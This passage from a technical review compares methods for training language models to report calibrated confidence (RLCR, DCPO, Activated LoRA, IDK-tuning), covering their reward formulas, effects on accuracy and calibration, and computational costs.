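A simpler problem is that RLCR uses one reward for the whole response. In the formula that Wang and colleagues give, training subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The resulting number, the advantage, sets how strongly training encourages every token in that response. Here is a group of four:

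| Response | RLCR reward | Advantage with RLCR | Advantage from correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confidence 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1 |
| Right, confidence 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.9 | −0.81 | −1.47 | −1 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.27 | −1 |

RLCR barely discourages the reasoning in the last response, although its answer is just as wrong as the one above it.

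In DCPO, a method from Ma and colleagues, the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a delimiter, then its confidence. The tokens before the delimiter get an advantage based only on correctness. The confidence tokens get a separate advantage based on the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target is the average of the answer's own grade and the success rate of the eight responses in its group. A mask applies each advantage only to its own part of the response. The separation is still incomplete because both parts update the same weights.

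Using the absolute difference can reward overconfidence. If a model solves a problem 70% of the time and can't tell which of its answers are right, the targets are 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. The average absolute error is smallest at a confidence of 0.85, whereas the average squared error is smallest at the correct value, 0.70.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and averaged the results over five benchmarks. GRPO here rewards correctness alone.

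| Training | Asked for confidence in the test? | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 49.0% | 0.311 |
| None | Yes | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | No | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO | Yes | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Yes | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Yes | 60.8% | 0.128 |

When a model wasn't asked for its confidence, the ECE is calculated from the probability of its response. Asking the GRPO model to state its confidence, which it wasn't trained to do, lowered its accuracy by 3 percentage points. RLCR is 3.9 points less accurate than GRPO when GRPO isn't asked for its confidence, but only 0.9 points less accurate when both are asked. DCPO states its confidence and still matches GRPO's best accuracy, so stating confidence doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

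The cleanest evidence for separation is that removing it while keeping the rest of DCPO lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 57.3% and raised the ECE from 0.128 to 0.258. But the damage to accuracy depends on the task. On MATH-500, the largest of the mathematics benchmarks, RLCR and DCPO both scored 90.2%. On the hard programming problems of LiveCodeBench v5, RLCR solved 26.7%, compared with 31.4% for DCPO and 32.0% for GRPO.

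Whether this training appears to reduce accuracy depends on the baseline. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) reward a confidence *p* with 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one, which is algebraically the same as RLCR's reward. They compared their trained model only with the untrained one, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 24.5% to 27.4%. RLCR also beats the untrained model in Ma and colleagues' experiment. The loss in accuracy appears only in comparison with a model given the same amount of training on correctness alone, and Damani and colleagues found that loss to be about one percentage point on HotpotQA.

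### What the remedies cost

**Masking wrong answers.** Self-REF and CalibSFT leave the model's wrong answers out of the loss, which adds almost no computation. Masking doesn't fully protect the model's answers, because learning the report still changes weights the model uses to answer. Results for supervised training vary. Steyvers and colleagues found no significant change in GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy after confidence training (an increase of 0.01, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.03). In Guo and colleagues' tests, two supervised methods lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 24.5% to 21.1% and 22.4%.

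Adding ordinary prompts with report-free responses to the training data should help the model keep its general skills and learn when not to report, though it lengthens training. No experiment on self-reports appears to have tested this by changing only the data mix. Training on responses from another model or from human writers may change the model's style or answers, so the model's own earlier responses are safer.

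A developer can also keep the trained model close to the original without extra data, as Kapoor and colleagues did with a divergence penalty. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) extends this approach to questions that lack necessary information, such as the cost of a phone call at an unstated rate. A frozen copy of the model gets a two-sentence instruction to abstain when appropriate, and the trained copy learns to match the frozen copy's token probabilities without the instruction. Ten training steps on a single unanswerable question improved accuracy on seven benchmarks for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and preserved their safety refusals. The method relies on caution that a prompt can already produce, so it may not help when the model is confident but wrong about a fact.

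DCPO rewards the answer and the report separately, so it requires software that can find where the answer ends and the report begins. A 1-point penalty helped reduce the share of responses that broke the required format from 1.6% at the start of training to 0.15% at the end. Responses were no longer than with GRPO, at about 1,300 tokens. DCPO also has to train confidence alongside reasoning, on fresh responses from the current model. Without that, accuracy fell to 56.3%.

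**Switching on an adapter for the report.** A developer can put the report into LoRA matrices and activate them only after the model has answered. With ordinary LoRA, the software then has to process the whole conversation again, because the new weights change the model's stored vectors for every earlier token. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, avoid this by applying the adapter only from a chosen token onwards:

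$$W_t = \begin{cases} W & t < t_{\text{on}} \\ W + \Delta & t \ge t_{\text{on}} \end{cases}$$

Here *W* is an original weight matrix, Δ is the adapter's addition, and $t_{\text{on}}$ is the position of the first token that activates the adapter. Each hidden state depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so every state before $t_{\text{on}}$ is identical to the original model's, and the adapter can't change an answer that comes before that point. The report can still affect later turns if it stays in the conversation, so software may need to remove it.

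Greenewald and colleagues built an uncertainty adapter for IBM's Granite 3.2 8B. After a four-token signal, it writes a digit from 0 (5% confidence) to 9 (95%). Its digits differed from the targets by 0.49 on average, compared with 0.50 for ordinary LoRA. The targets were estimates from another calibration method, so this difference measures how well the adapter copied those estimates, not how well it predicted correctness.

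Because the adapter can't change how the model processes the question and answer, it sometimes needs larger matrices than ordinary LoRA. On seven other tasks and four models, ordinary LoRA scored only 0.6 percentage points higher on average, but results varied widely. On one Hindi task, Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.1% with ordinary LoRA and 35.2% with the activated version. But the activated adapter's own step ran two to seven times faster on 250-token prompts, and more than 20 times faster for most models on the longest prompts. Developers also need software that supports the switch. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes implementations for PEFT and vLLM, two widely used open-source packages.

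### Where each format can interfere

The formats can be ordered by how directly they can affect an answer:

| Format | How it can affect the answer | Support for its place in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Head on a frozen model | It can't | Certain by construction |
| Adapter switched on after the answer | It can't | Proved |
| Number, word or token after the answer | Through shared weights | Measured, with mixed results |
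| Number, word or token before the answer | Through shared weights, and as text the model reads while answering | Mostly expected |
| Marker during the reasoning | The same, at many points | Measured inside one model |
| Token that competes with the answer | It can replace the answer at any step | Certain that it can, but the size of the damage varies |

A head can still lead to over-refusal if software withholds low-scoring answers, but those answers still exist, and lowering the threshold releases them.

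Guo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the middle of the order. They trained one version of a model to write a confidence number after its answer and another to write an "uncertain" marker during its reasoning. Training for the number changed the model's token probabilities almost only at the number, while training for the marker also changed them at nearby tokens. The geometry of the hidden states at the number stayed nearly the same, but the hidden states at the marker moved further from the original in the later layers.

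Despite these internal changes, the marker version's average accuracy on six datasets rose from 17.7% to 28.5%. Part of the gain may come from finishing more responses, since the share that ended with a proper answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. A larger internal change is therefore a reason to test for damage but isn't evidence of it.

The main evidence on reports given before the answer comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that confidence prefixes changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points in either direction compared with plain refusal training. This difference is too small to show that early reports do more harm than late ones.

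A competing token affects every prediction. If it has probability *q* and the other raw scores stay the same, every other token's probability is multiplied by 1 − *q*. Their order doesn't change, so blocking the token would restore the original answer. But training also changes the other scores, which blocking the token can't undo. In IDK-tuning, this lasting damage was small on summaries, but the model lost many correct answers on PopQA when the token was active.
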